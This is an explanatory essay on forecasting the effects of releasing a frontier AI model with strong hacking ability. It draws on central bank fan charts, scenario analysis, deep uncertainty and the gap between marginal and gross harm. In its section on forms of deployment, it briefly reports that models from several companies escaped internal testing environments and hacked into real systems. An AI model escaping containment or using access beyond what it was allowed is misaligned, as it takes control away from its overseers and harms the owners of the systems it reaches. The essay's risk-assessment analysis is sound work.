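# Forecasting the impact of AI deployments before the decision: central cases, adverse cases and deep uncertainty

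## What an impact assessment before a decision contains

An ex-ante impact assessment estimates, before anyone decides, what each option would cause. Governments write these assessments for regulations, dams and tax changes, and central banks and bank supervisors do something similar before they change interest rates or capital rules. An assessment usually contains a central forecast, one or more adverse cases and a statement of how uncertain both are. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) now face decisions that call for the same kind of assessment, but with much less evidence to base it on.

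Suppose one such developer has finished a model with strong hacking ability. In tests the model finds flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them, a skill that serves the people who repair software as well as the people who break into it. The developer has three options:

- Holding back: nobody outside the company uses the model for a year.
- Limited release: vetted users get access, such as security firms, the maintainers of major software and the people who defend hospital networks.
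- General release: anyone with an account can use the model on the developer's servers, behind filters that refuse plainly criminal requests.

The developer is hypothetical, but companies took versions of all three options in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too good at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (AI Safety Newsletter). In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). A company can also combine the options. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) described a plan to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power.

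### The parts, worked on one release

The options in an impact assessment need more precise wording than they usually get. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead reports that the six weeks applied to the early training of the company's next model, which moved from November to January. It also describes a separate pause on general release, with no set end date, until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers (filters that detect attempts at abuse), and a limit on staff use of one frontier model while testing continued. An assessor who lists "delay" as an option could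 mean any of these three measures, which would have quite different effects.

Next comes the counterfactual, which is what would happen if the developer did not take the option. The effect of an option is a difference:

effect = outcome with the option − outcome under the counterfactual

Suppose tax revenue is 100 this year and would reach 110 next year under present law, or 107 with a tax cut. Revenue rises by 7 even with the cut, but the cut still costs 3 because revenue would otherwise have reached 110. A before-and-after comparison would also mislead in a decision about releasing an AI model. Even if the model is not released, rivals release their own models, criminals get better with the tools they already have, and software companies keep patching. Comparing next year's break-ins with this year's would attribute the effects of all these changes to the release.

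Holding back deployment is often the right counterfactual. Its effect is then zero by definition, because effects are measured against it, and a hurried reader may take that to mean holding back does no harm.

Third, an assessment specifies which outcomes it measures. This is awkward for the hacking model because the same fact can count as both a benefit and a harm. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI also said that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This capability is a large benefit to a defender with a year to patch, but in the wrong hands it is a hazard to a hospital that runs an old kernel and never updates it. An assessment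 needs outcomes such as break-ins, hours of hospital downtime, money lost and flaws repaired before anyone exploited them, which OpenAI's figures don't measure. The assessor has to choose among these outcomes and say whose losses count before running any numbers.

The time horizon can decide the result. In the example, the model is held back for a year. An assessment that also stops after a year counts every postponed attack as a benefit of holding back, including attacks that simply move to month thirteen, when the model comes out. A three-year horizon would include those later attacks, along with any repairs that the delay allowed time for. It would also require a forecast of AI and cybercrime three years ahead, in which few people should have much confidence.

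The central forecast is the single path in the middle of the possible outcomes, given stated assumptions. The stated range is the published interval or distribution around that path, which central banks often draw as a fan chart with bands that widen into the future. An adverse case is a coherent path, worse than the central forecast, used to test the decision. It differs from the bad end of the stated range, though people confuse the two. The bad end of a range may be only a number for one quantity, such as break-ins per month. In an adverse case, several things go wrong together. For example, a criminal group gets past the vetting, the software vendors are slow to patch, and several hospitals lose their systems in the same week.

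*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND, sorts nearly the same material under four headings: the actions open to the decision-maker, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures for ranking results, and the relationships among the other three. In the release decision, the date of a rival's launch is an outside uncertainty, and how quickly a newly found flaw leads to a patch or an attack is a relationship. The last heading is useful because relationships are the easiest thing to leave out. An assessor can carefully list options, outcomes and dates and still not write down why access to the model would lead to more break-ins, or fewer.

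### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Impact assessments contain several kinds of statement about the future, which differ in what the author vouches for. Readers tend to take them all for forecasts.

| Statement | What its author vouches for | Example from the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The outcome itself, including a guess at what the developer will decide | Hospital break-ins will rise next year. |
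| Conditional forecast | The outcome, provided that a named condition holds | If the developer chooses general release, hospital break-ins will rise next year. |
| Projection | Only the working-out from the assumptions | If criminals take up this model as fast as the last one, and patching gets no quicker, break-ins rise by so much. |
| Scenario | That the path follows from its assumptions; a probability is optional | A gang defeats the filters in March, sells access, and reaches three hospital groups before the patches do. |

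Climate science has the most settled usage of "prediction" and "projection". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, uses "prediction" for an estimate of how the climate will evolve and "projection" for a simulated response to an assumed path of emissions. The *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from CPUC, California's utilities regulator, repeats the wording. The IPCC (2014) calls baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or plan to adopt, "counterfactual constructions" and says that it does not intend them as predictions. Economists use these words more loosely, and many official "projections" are in effect conditional forecasts.

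An impact assessment is essentially a set of conditional forecasts, one for each option. The developer will take only one option, so assessors can check only that option's forecast against what happens. If the developer holds the model back and the year passes without incident, nobody learns directly whether general release would have gone badly. An assessor's track record therefore builds up slowly and covers only the options that decision-makers chose.

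Lempert and colleagues use "scenario" to mean one guess about how the world works combined with one choice of strategy, so "slow patching with general release" and "slow patching with limited release" are two scenarios. Most writers would call slow patching the scenario and then try each option against it. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the two usages produce different counts of scenarios.

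### Known risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A range around a forecast makes sense only if the forecaster has some basis for the odds. Under known risk, both the possible outcomes and their probabilities are clear, as with a fair die or the yearly rate of stolen passwords at a company that has kept logs for a decade. Under ambiguity, the possible outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961, an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. Whether a rival will release an equally capable model within six months is also ambiguous, because informed people could reasonably put the probability at 20% or 70%.

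Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert and colleagues define it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the model that describes how the main forces act on each other;
2. the probability distributions for the model's important variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The hacking model plausibly meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty. Security engineers can disagree about the mechanism, namely whether making flaws easier to find helps attackers more, because they need only one way in, or defenders, because they can search their own code first. Even engineers who agree on the mechanism may assign different probabilities to how many criminals would get past the vetting. People can also differ in their values. A hospital director and the maintainer of a free software library could accept every number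 in the assessment and still want different decisions, because the director bears the outages and the maintainer gets the repairs. More data would narrow the first two disagreements but do little to resolve the third.

According to Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, probability cannot handle some kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about a model's structure and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They consider these kinds more important than the ones probability can handle, and quote the systems analyst Edward Quade, who considered ordinary chance variation "among the least of our worries".

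Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, even if each party can assign its own. A subjectivist statistician would object that the category is empty because anybody can put a probability on anything, and the objection has some force for a person deciding alone. But if the developer's chief scientist holds a coherent 5% for a disaster, the regulator holds an equally coherent 40%, and neither can show the other a mistake, their estimates can't settle how likely the disaster is. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that in such conditions, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He has spent more than twenty years developing the alternative, so he is hardly a neutral judge. But his argument is plausible, because people who dislike a decision that rests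 on one contested number will attack the number.

### Where the practice comes from and who does the writing

The practice developed in several places, for different reasons. An early example is the environmental statement required by the National Environmental Policy Act, which Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. A US federal agency that proposes a major project has to describe its effects, the alternatives to it and any irreversible commitment of resources. Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, partly to get figures that did not come from the White House. The office projects revenue and spending assuming that present law continues, then subtracts that baseline from its projection under each bill, as in the tax example above. In 1981 Ronald Reagan issued an executive order requiring regulatory impact analysis for major federal rules, and the European Commission set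 up its own system from 2002. Bank stress tests, in which supervisors assess whether banks would survive a severe recession, became prominent during the recession in 2009.

Impact assessments differ in how independent their writers are from the decision-maker. In the United States, the agency that wants a regulation usually writes the analysis of it, and the White House budget office reviews it. Budget forecasts, by contrast, increasingly come from bodies independent of ministers, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010.

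Frontier AI developers mostly assess themselves, though some jurisdictions now require parts of the assessment by law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a few developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A safety case is narrower than an impact assessment because it defends one option against a standard of acceptable risk and need not consider what defenders lose while the model is withheld. Studies of early AI audits, reviewed in the same paper, found that in many "external" assessments the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might be able to block publication of bad results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), himself a developer, puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles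 for legislation.

### Forms of deployment, and which of them a developer can undo

The old environmental question about irreversible commitments applies very well to AI, because forms of deployment differ a good deal in what the developer can take back. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether inside the developer, to selected users, to the public or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let whoever has them run it).

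Internal deployment seems the easiest to reverse, since the company only has to end its own staff's access. It also gets the least scrutiny. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. The effects can also reach outside the company. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. In the running example, holding the model back therefore still carries some risk unless the developer also stops its own staff from using it, and the assessment has to state whether it will.

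With hosted access, whether limited or general, the model stays on servers the developer controls. The developer can widen access in steps. NDTV reported that OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with selected customers of its tier for advanced security work and planned to add the tier's other approved customers over the following weeks. Access can also shrink quickly. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the US government ordered it restricted within days.

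Shutting down a hosted model does not recover what users have already obtained from it. An attacker who used the model to get a working exploit still has it after the shutdown. Some users may also have copied part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI says it sees groups attempting this.

Releasing downloadable weights is the hardest deployment to reverse. Once other people hold copies, the developer can do little more than withdraw the official version and ask people to stop using the model. For this reason, general release in the running example means hosted access, and publishing the weights would be a fourth option with its own assessment. Theft can turn any hosted or internal option into that fourth one without anyone choosing it. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has been building computing systems that better protect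 its weights, presumably because of this risk.

### What a new model lacks

The official methods rely on past data and agreed measures. Budget forecasters have decades of tax receipts, bank supervisors have earlier recessions, and both use units that their critics also accept, such as dollars and percentage points of unemployment. Forecasters have little of either for a new frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues describe historical data as sparse or absent, particularly for harms of low probability and high severity. They also find little research explicitly on risk measures for frontier AI, and some publications mention measures but barely explain where they come from. Discrimination is hard to estimate clearly by any method, and there is no relevant history for loss of control over a model. Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps, but Ziosi and colleagues add that its proper use and its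 limits in this field remain underexplored. The developer in the example would know how often its model succeeds in a set of test break-ins, but would have very little evidence for turning that success rate into a number of hospitals.

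## The central forecast and its stated range

Central banks have much of the evidence that AI developers lack, including decades of inflation figures and a record of their own mistakes. Their forecasts therefore show how the method works in favourable conditions. The Bank of England has documented its inflation forecast especially well. The forecast informs the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), who set the Bank's interest rate and aim for 2% inflation.

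### From assumptions to a single path

A forecaster first chooses what to take as given. These conditioning assumptions usually cover things that other people decide or that are hard to forecast. The Bank takes its paths for interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, where traders already agree prices for later dates. It takes its path for taxes and spending from the government's announced plans. It then uses an economic model to estimate what those paths imply for inflation, output and jobs.

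Forecasters use judgement both before and after they run the model. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 paper by the Bank economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley, describes the sequence. At a first meeting the MPC agreed the main assumptions and risks without seeing a forecast. The staff turned those decisions into a draft, the committee asked for changes at a second meeting, and a third allowed for fine-tuning. Members who thought the result didn't fit their view could ask the staff to change the assumptions or the probabilities. Agreeing the assumptions first makes it harder to choose them to produce a preferred forecast, although the later meetings partly undo this.

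A poor assumption can distort the whole forecast. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, a speech he gave as a member of the MPC, described how this happened at the Bank. Market interest rates include a premium for risk, so they have recently been higher than the rates investors expected. A forecast that assumes such high rates should show a weak economy, with inflation falling below target. The Bank's published forecasts nevertheless put inflation close to 2% after two or three years, which was consistent with its model only if something else boosted demand. That boost never came, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the errors were persistently in one direction. Each forecast also started from the previous one, with the latest news added, so the distortion could build up unnoticed.

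A forecast that failed because one of its assumptions failed is hard to grade. Taylor cites the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which traced much of the peak error of late 2022 to energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to other global factors. If the Bank had known those prices in advance, its models would have predicted much of the inflation, and Taylor finds it strange to call this a failure. He has a point about the models, but anyone who based a decision on the 2021 forecast also relied on its energy assumption. In the release decision, the equivalent assumption might be the date of a rival's launch. If the rival launched early and the developer's assessment failed as a result, the developer could hardly defend the assessment by saying that its model of cybercrime was sound.

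The forecaster also has to decide whether to publish the mode, the median or the mean as the central value. The mode is the most likely value, the median has half the probability on each side, and the mean is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The three are equal in a symmetric bell curve but can differ widely in a lopsided distribution.

The Bank of England chose the mode for its central projection, which in practice gives a path on which the main risks do not occur. The February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) called this projection a reasonable baseline if neither persistent inflation nor weak demand materialised to a meaningful degree. Such a path is easy to explain and debate, but anyone adding up expected losses needs the mean, because a small chance of a very bad outcome raises the mean loss without changing the mode.

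### How forecasters make a range

The most common way to set a forecast's range is to look at past errors. According to *Censored density forecasts*, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Australia, Canada and Sweden all gauge their uncertainty at least partly this way. From 1993 to early 1996, the Bank of England drew a shaded band around its inflation forecast, extending above and below it by the average error of the previous ten years. Inflation could be expected to fall inside the band just over half the time. The Bank stopped using the band partly because many readers mistook its edges for the highest and lowest possible values.

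Forecasters can adjust the record of past errors for present conditions. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exhibit from a December 2018 briefing for the US Federal Reserve's rate-setters. It estimates how wrong the staff's growth forecast for the next year could be, given the state of the economy and financial markets at the time. The 5th percentile of the error is −1.7 percentage points and the 95th is +1.9. If the growth forecast were 2.5%, that range would run from near stagnation to a boom.

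The other Federal Reserve range came from simulation. An analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, draws a value from each, runs the model and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results becomes the range. Simulation is attractive for anything new because it needs no record of past forecasts, but it does need a defensible model and defensible input distributions.

It also needs an assumption about which inputs move together, and this can matter as much as the distributions. Suppose two inputs each add a spread (standard deviation) of 1 to the total. The total has a spread of about 1.4 if they are independent and 2 if they always rise and fall together. In the hacking model, slow patching and heavy criminal use might well go together, because unpatched systems attract criminals.

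Expert judgement is the third method, and in practice it also influences the other two. The MPC could widen or narrow the range that past errors implied. Britton and his co-authors warned that forecasters are always tempted to believe the present is unusually uncertain. More formal exercises ask experts separately for, say, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and some also test the experts on questions with known answers to see how often their ranges contain the right answer.

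The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, requires US agencies to do a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's annual effects exceed $1 billion. It suggests asking experts for probability distributions for poorly known inputs and combining them by simulation. The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023, and in January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. Many decisions about frontier models would probably exceed the $1 billion threshold if they were federal rules, but the circular applies to agencies, not to companies that release products.

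### The distribution behind the fan chart

In February 1996 the Bank replaced its shaded band with the fan chart. The chart's red bands come from a bell curve whose two halves can have different widths. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces this curve to a book by the German scholar Gustav Fechner that appeared after his death, in 1897. If m is the mode, s₁ the spread below it and s₂ the spread above it, the height of the curve at x is:

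A × exp(−(x − m)² / 2s₁²) for x below m

A × exp(−(x − m)² / 2s₂²) for x above m

where A = √(2/π) / (s₁ + s₂)

The constant A makes the total probability equal 1 and lets the two halves meet at the mode. Two useful results follow:

probability above the mode = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

mean = m + √(2/π) × (s₂ − s₁)

If a forecast has a mode of 2, with a spread of 1 below it and 2 above it, the mode, or "most likely" value, has a 2/3 probability of being too low. The mean is 2 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or about 2.8, so the mode understates the average outcome by about 0.8. The median is about 2.6.

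The skew is hard to see in the Bank's fan chart. The Bank drew the darkest band around the mode so that it held 10% of the probability, then added paler bands in pairs until the fan covered 90%. In the worked case, the darkest band runs from about 1.9 to 2.25, so it contains neither the median nor the mean. The whole fan runs from about 0.4 to 5.3. Of the 10% left outside, about 3.3% lies below the fan and 6.7% above it. A reader who assumes that 5% lies on each side would underestimate the chance of an outcome above the fan.

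To calculate the extra width on one side, the staff ran the model with a plausible alternative assumption for each lopsided risk and multiplied the change in the forecast by the probability that the MPC gave that assumption. They added up the results and treated the total as the gap between the mean and the mode. For example, a gap of 0.8 could come from a 30% chance of something that adds 2 points (0.6) plus a 20% chance of something that adds 1 point (0.2). One such risk arose in 1997, when members of several building societies received windfalls as the societies turned into banks. The Bank's central view was that people would spend little of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be above that level than below it.

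Each step of the method can be checked, but the result depends on the probabilities that the MPC gives to a limited number of named risks. The formula then spreads those guesses smoothly over every possible outcome. As *When growth at risk hits the fan* points out, the two-piece normal allows for lopsidedness but not fat tails. Each half thins out as quickly as an ordinary bell curve, so the chart assigns very little probability to the extreme outcomes that matter most in a disaster.

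### Bernanke's criticism and the missing forecast of April 2026

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting on 12 April 2024, after the worst inflation in decades. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes his view that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little public attention. He wanted the Bank to drop them and use scenarios more. He also disliked the mixture of staff projections and committee opinion, which might produce a projection that "no-one believes in", as Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* puts it. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

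Not everyone thought scenarios would be an improvement. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from professional Bank watchers. One of them, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise the premium investors demand. The Bank's forecasts may also have been better than their reputation. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that its inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite recent large errors.

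The change in practice went furthest in 2026, when war in the Middle East had sharply raised oil and gas prices and nobody knew how long the disruption would last. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and named none as the central projection. In the table, "second-round effects" means workers and firms responding to higher energy prices by raising wages and other prices.

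| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the period | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three scenarios assumed the same market path for interest rates, so they are conditional forecasts, just as the usual forecast is. They don't indicate how likely each scenario is. The statistical test that Adrian and colleagues propose for such scenarios belongs in the discussion of how to choose adverse cases.

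Taylor's speech two months later was largely about the missing central forecast and fan chart. He could find only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when the Bank published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. That scenario was the committee's best guess, whereas nobody had built scenarios A, B or C to be one. He argued that the central forecast exists even when the Bank doesn't publish it, because whoever writes a scenario has to know what it departs from. The uncertainty also remains when the Bank leaves out the fan chart.

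Taylor then added the missing path, which he called Scenario T, for traditional. It uses market energy prices and the MPC's usual judgement about second-round effects, and it lies between A and B. Without it, the published scenarios were hard to interpret, because energy prices and second-round effects rise together from A to C and a reader can't tell how much each contributes to inflation. Taylor filled in all nine combinations of the two. The energy shock accounts for most of the effect on inflation in the first year, while second-round effects matter more in the second and third years. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one for the forecast. B is the middle of the three, so the Bank may have unintentionally given readers a central forecast.

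Taylor and Bernanke are closer on the fan chart than their conclusions suggest. Taylor would keep it, but he concedes that the Bank mixed statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgement and had no companion tool for extreme events. Adrian and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between scenarios and a probability distribution. Scenarios describe how bad outcomes could come about, and a distribution gives the probability of such outcomes, so a policymaker needs both to estimate the probability of a recession that starts in the financial system. This seems right, and it suggests that replacing the fan chart with scenarios, as Bernanke recommends, would explain the risks better but leave out their probabilities. Eight of the nine MPC members still voted in April to keep the interest rate at 3.75%. It is hard to see how they could have done so without some private view of which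 scenario was more likely.

Within three months, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July again included a central projection, developed from a staff proposal, that most of the MPC agreed was a reasonable baseline. The report also included a milder and an adverse scenario, with a warning that the three together did not reflect the full distribution of risks. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November used the same format. By then energy prices had risen again, and the central projection put inflation at around 5% in mid-2027. In April, only Scenario C had come close to that figure. In about six months, the middle of the forecast had moved most of the way from Scenario B to Scenario C, the worst case published in April.

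The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a different compromise during the same war. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) for April replaced the traditional baseline with a "reference forecast", which put world growth in 2026 at 3.1%. This assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year, in line with commodity prices on 10 March. Growth was 2.5% in an adverse scenario and about 2% in a severe one. The IMF attached no probabilities, but it did state that the worse scenarios became steadily more likely as the fighting went on. The new name is more honest than the old one because it makes clear that the number depends on an assumption and does not present it as a best guess, though newspapers will presumably still report 3.1% as the forecast.

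The IMF also said it would have forecast growth of 3.4% without the war, so by its estimate the war lowered the forecast by 0.3 points. The forecast fell by only 0.2 points from January's 3.3% because good news elsewhere offset a third of the war's effect.

### Incredible certitude, and the demand for a number

*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), by the economist Charles Manski, raises a deeper objection, to the single number itself. It uses "incredible certitude" to describe predictions made exact by assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. Its leading example is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, in March 2010, that Barack Obama's health care legislation would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate came without a range, although the law would change how insurers, employers, doctors and patients behaved in ways that nobody could predict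 closely. Manski thought that Congress and the press had settled into a convention of treating the office's numbers as facts, and he did not accuse the office of bias.

This reflects what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, under which a conclusion becomes less credible as the analyst's assumptions become stronger. Weak assumptions that most people accept may support only a wide interval. Stronger ones narrow the interval, eventually to a point, but fewer people accept them. Manski recommends that analysts start with the weak assumptions and show what each further one adds, so that readers can see which part of the result comes from evidence and which from assumption. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two analysts make different strong assumptions and reach exact, contradictory answers. The chief scientist and the regulator, who put the probability of a disaster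 at 5% and 40%, could easily end up in this position.

The usual reply is that decision makers need a number. Manski himself retells a story in which an economist offers Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast, and the president answers that ranges are for cattle. A stronger argument is that budget rules compare a bill's cost with a limit, and Congress can't determine whether the bill complies from an interval that straddles the limit. A range also encourages each side to quote the end it likes. If the office published only a range, somebody less careful would soon supply the number, much as Taylor expects markets and commentators to fill the gap when a central bank doesn't share its view.

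This reply justifies publishing a number, but not leaving out the range. The office could publish $138 billion for the budget rule and an interval for everyone else. The single number does no harm if the same option is best across the whole interval. But if the best option changes within it, the people who chose the assumptions behind the number have in effect made the decision without anybody noticing.

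### A range without past errors

The developer of the hacking model can't copy the Bank's first step, because a new kind of model has no run of past errors. How much this matters depends partly on how many errors a forecaster would otherwise have. If a forecaster has n past errors and the next one comes from the same process, the chance that it will fall outside a range covering all the earlier ones is 2/(n + 1). With 40 errors, or ten years of quarterly forecasts, that is about 5%, if one treats the errors as independent. With errors from three earlier model releases, it is 50%.

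Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. If the developer's earlier models could explain a published flaw but couldn't find a new one, its past errors in forecasting misuse come from a time when criminals still needed skill. Those errors may be of little use for forecasting misuse when criminals no longer need it. The Bank had a similar problem in 2022, when its past errors came mostly from years without a large energy shock. But the Bank was dealing with an unusual value of a familiar quantity, while the developer may be dealing with a new quantity.

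That leaves judgement and simulation, either of which can produce a range for a new model that looks as official as a fan chart. The width of the Bank's range started from its past forecast errors, but the width of a simulated range starts from what somebody thought plausible. If all the experts share a wrong idea of how attackers work, their combined distribution will be narrow and wrong. The developer should therefore tell readers where the width came from, because "nine outcomes in ten fall in this range, if our risk model is right" is a much weaker claim than "nine of our last ten forecasts fell in this range".

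### Gross harm, marginal harm and the missing 12 units

The counterfactual is usually clearer for an interest rate decision than for an AI release. MPC members may disagree about how the economy will respond, but they know what it means to leave the rate at 3.75%. With an AI release, people disagree about what would happen without it, and that disagreement can outweigh everything else in the forecast.

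Suppose that general release of the hacking model causes 1 unit of harm a month, in whatever unit the assessor has chosen. Over a year that makes 12 units of gross harm. Now suppose that a rival will in any case publish an equivalent open model, one with downloadable weights, after four months. From then on, criminals could do the same damage with the open model, so holding back would prevent only the first four months of harm. The marginal harm, which is the difference from the counterfactual, is 4 units:

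gross harm = harm per month × months in the period

marginal harm = harm per month × months before an equivalent arrives

Both figures are correct, and a developer and its critics could each quote one in good faith. A forecast of the option's effect should use the marginal figure. That figure depends heavily on how long the open model takes to arrive, and estimates of this lag vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months on its composite index of capabilities. Over one year, a lag of three months gives 3 units of marginal harm and a lag of 22 months gives the full 12.

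The choice between mode and mean arises here too. If the lag has a 30% chance of being two months (2 units of marginal harm), a 50% chance of being four months (4 units) and a 20% chance of being more than a year (12 units), the most likely harm is 4 units but the mean is 0.6 + 2 + 2.4, or 5. The developer's central forecast of 4 would leave out a fifth of the expected harm, and nearly half of that harm comes from the least likely case. Manski would advise publishing the interval from 2 to 12 before anyone attaches probabilities, since the probabilities are what people would dispute.

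A measured lag may also be the wrong one to use. Epoch's estimates come from a period when the leading developers released their models, so makers of open models could study those models, learn what was possible and sometimes train on their answers. Had the leaders held back, the open models might have arrived later. Suppose that an equivalent appears after four months if the developer releases its model but after six if it doesn't. Release then causes 6 units of marginal harm, but an assessor who used the observed lag would report 4.

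Substitution may also be incomplete. Running a large open model takes hardware and some skill, so some misuse might stay with the hosted model. If a quarter of the harm in the last eight months would not have moved to the open model, the marginal harm rises from 4 units to 6. The "equivalent" open model might instead cause more than 1 unit of harm a month, because it lacks the hosted model's filters. That would make the world worse after month four whatever the developer did, so the marginal harm would stay at 4 units.

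The marginal method fails in a more troubling way when several developers use it at once. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, either model alone would cause the full 1 unit a month, and no open equivalent will appear within the year. Each developer assumes the other will release.

| | Second developer holds back | Second developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| First developer holds back | 0 units | 12 units |
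| First developer releases | 12 units | 12 units |

The first developer sees in the right-hand column that the harm is 12 units whether or not it releases its model, so it reports a marginal harm of zero. The second developer uses the bottom row in the same way and also reports zero. Both assessments are arithmetically correct, but both developers release their models, and neither assessment includes the resulting 12 units of harm.

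Allowing for doubt about whether the rival will release only partly corrects the undercount. If each developer thinks the other has a 70% chance of releasing, each counts 30% of the 12 units of harm, or 3.6. Together they report 7.2 units, still well short of 12. One could instead average over the two possible orders of release. Whoever releases first adds 12 units and whoever releases second adds none, so each developer is assigned 6. These shares add up to 12, but this is a rule for dividing blame and doesn't predict how much harm either developer could prevent by acting alone.

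The right calculation depends on who is deciding. A single developer that can't influence its rival should use the marginal figure and show the gross figure beside it, so that readers can see how much the counterfactual has removed. A regulator that can restrict both developers should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right and count all 12 units, as should the two developers if they can make an agreement and trust each other to keep it. If a developer's own restraint might change its rival's decision, treating the rival's release as fixed is the most convenient conditioning assumption in the assessment, and few readers will notice it.

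## How the adverse case is chosen

Forecasters have even more freedom in deciding how bad to make an adverse case than in choosing a central forecast, because nobody expects the adverse case to come true. An adverse case helps with a decision only if some options do better under it than others. If it is too mild, every option passes, and the developer of the hacking model learns nothing by testing general release against it. If it is too extreme, every option may fail. In a year when attackers shut down every hospital in the country, even holding the model back might look bad, since a thief could have stolen its weights. Officials in the United States and Britain have tried quite different ways of finding a useful level of severity.

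### Severity by published rule

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how far large American banks' capital would fall in an imagined recession. A bank whose capital falls further has to hold a larger buffer, so banks care a great deal about how severe the recession is.

The central bank starts with a path for unemployment and fits the other variables to it. In the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal from November of that year, it kept its existing rule for unemployment and added rules for share prices, market volatility and other variables. In most cases the unemployment rule works like this:

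peak unemployment = starting rate + 3 to 5 points, or 10% if that is higher

The peak comes after six to eight quarters, and unemployment rises fastest at the start, which gives banks less time to adapt. If R is the total rise and T the number of quarters to the peak, the rise after t quarters is:

R × (2t/T − t²/T²)

In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a rise in unemployment of nearly 5.5 points, to a peak of 10%. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* puts that peak in the third quarter of 2027 and the fall in share prices at 58%. Unemployment started at about 4.5%, so the 10% minimum determined the severity, because even a 5-point rise would have reached only 9.5%. With a peak after seven quarters, the formula puts nearly half of the rise in the first two. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describes the final 2026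 scenario as consistent with the guides in the proposed policy statement, so the new guides shaped a real test while the statement was still labelled a proposal.

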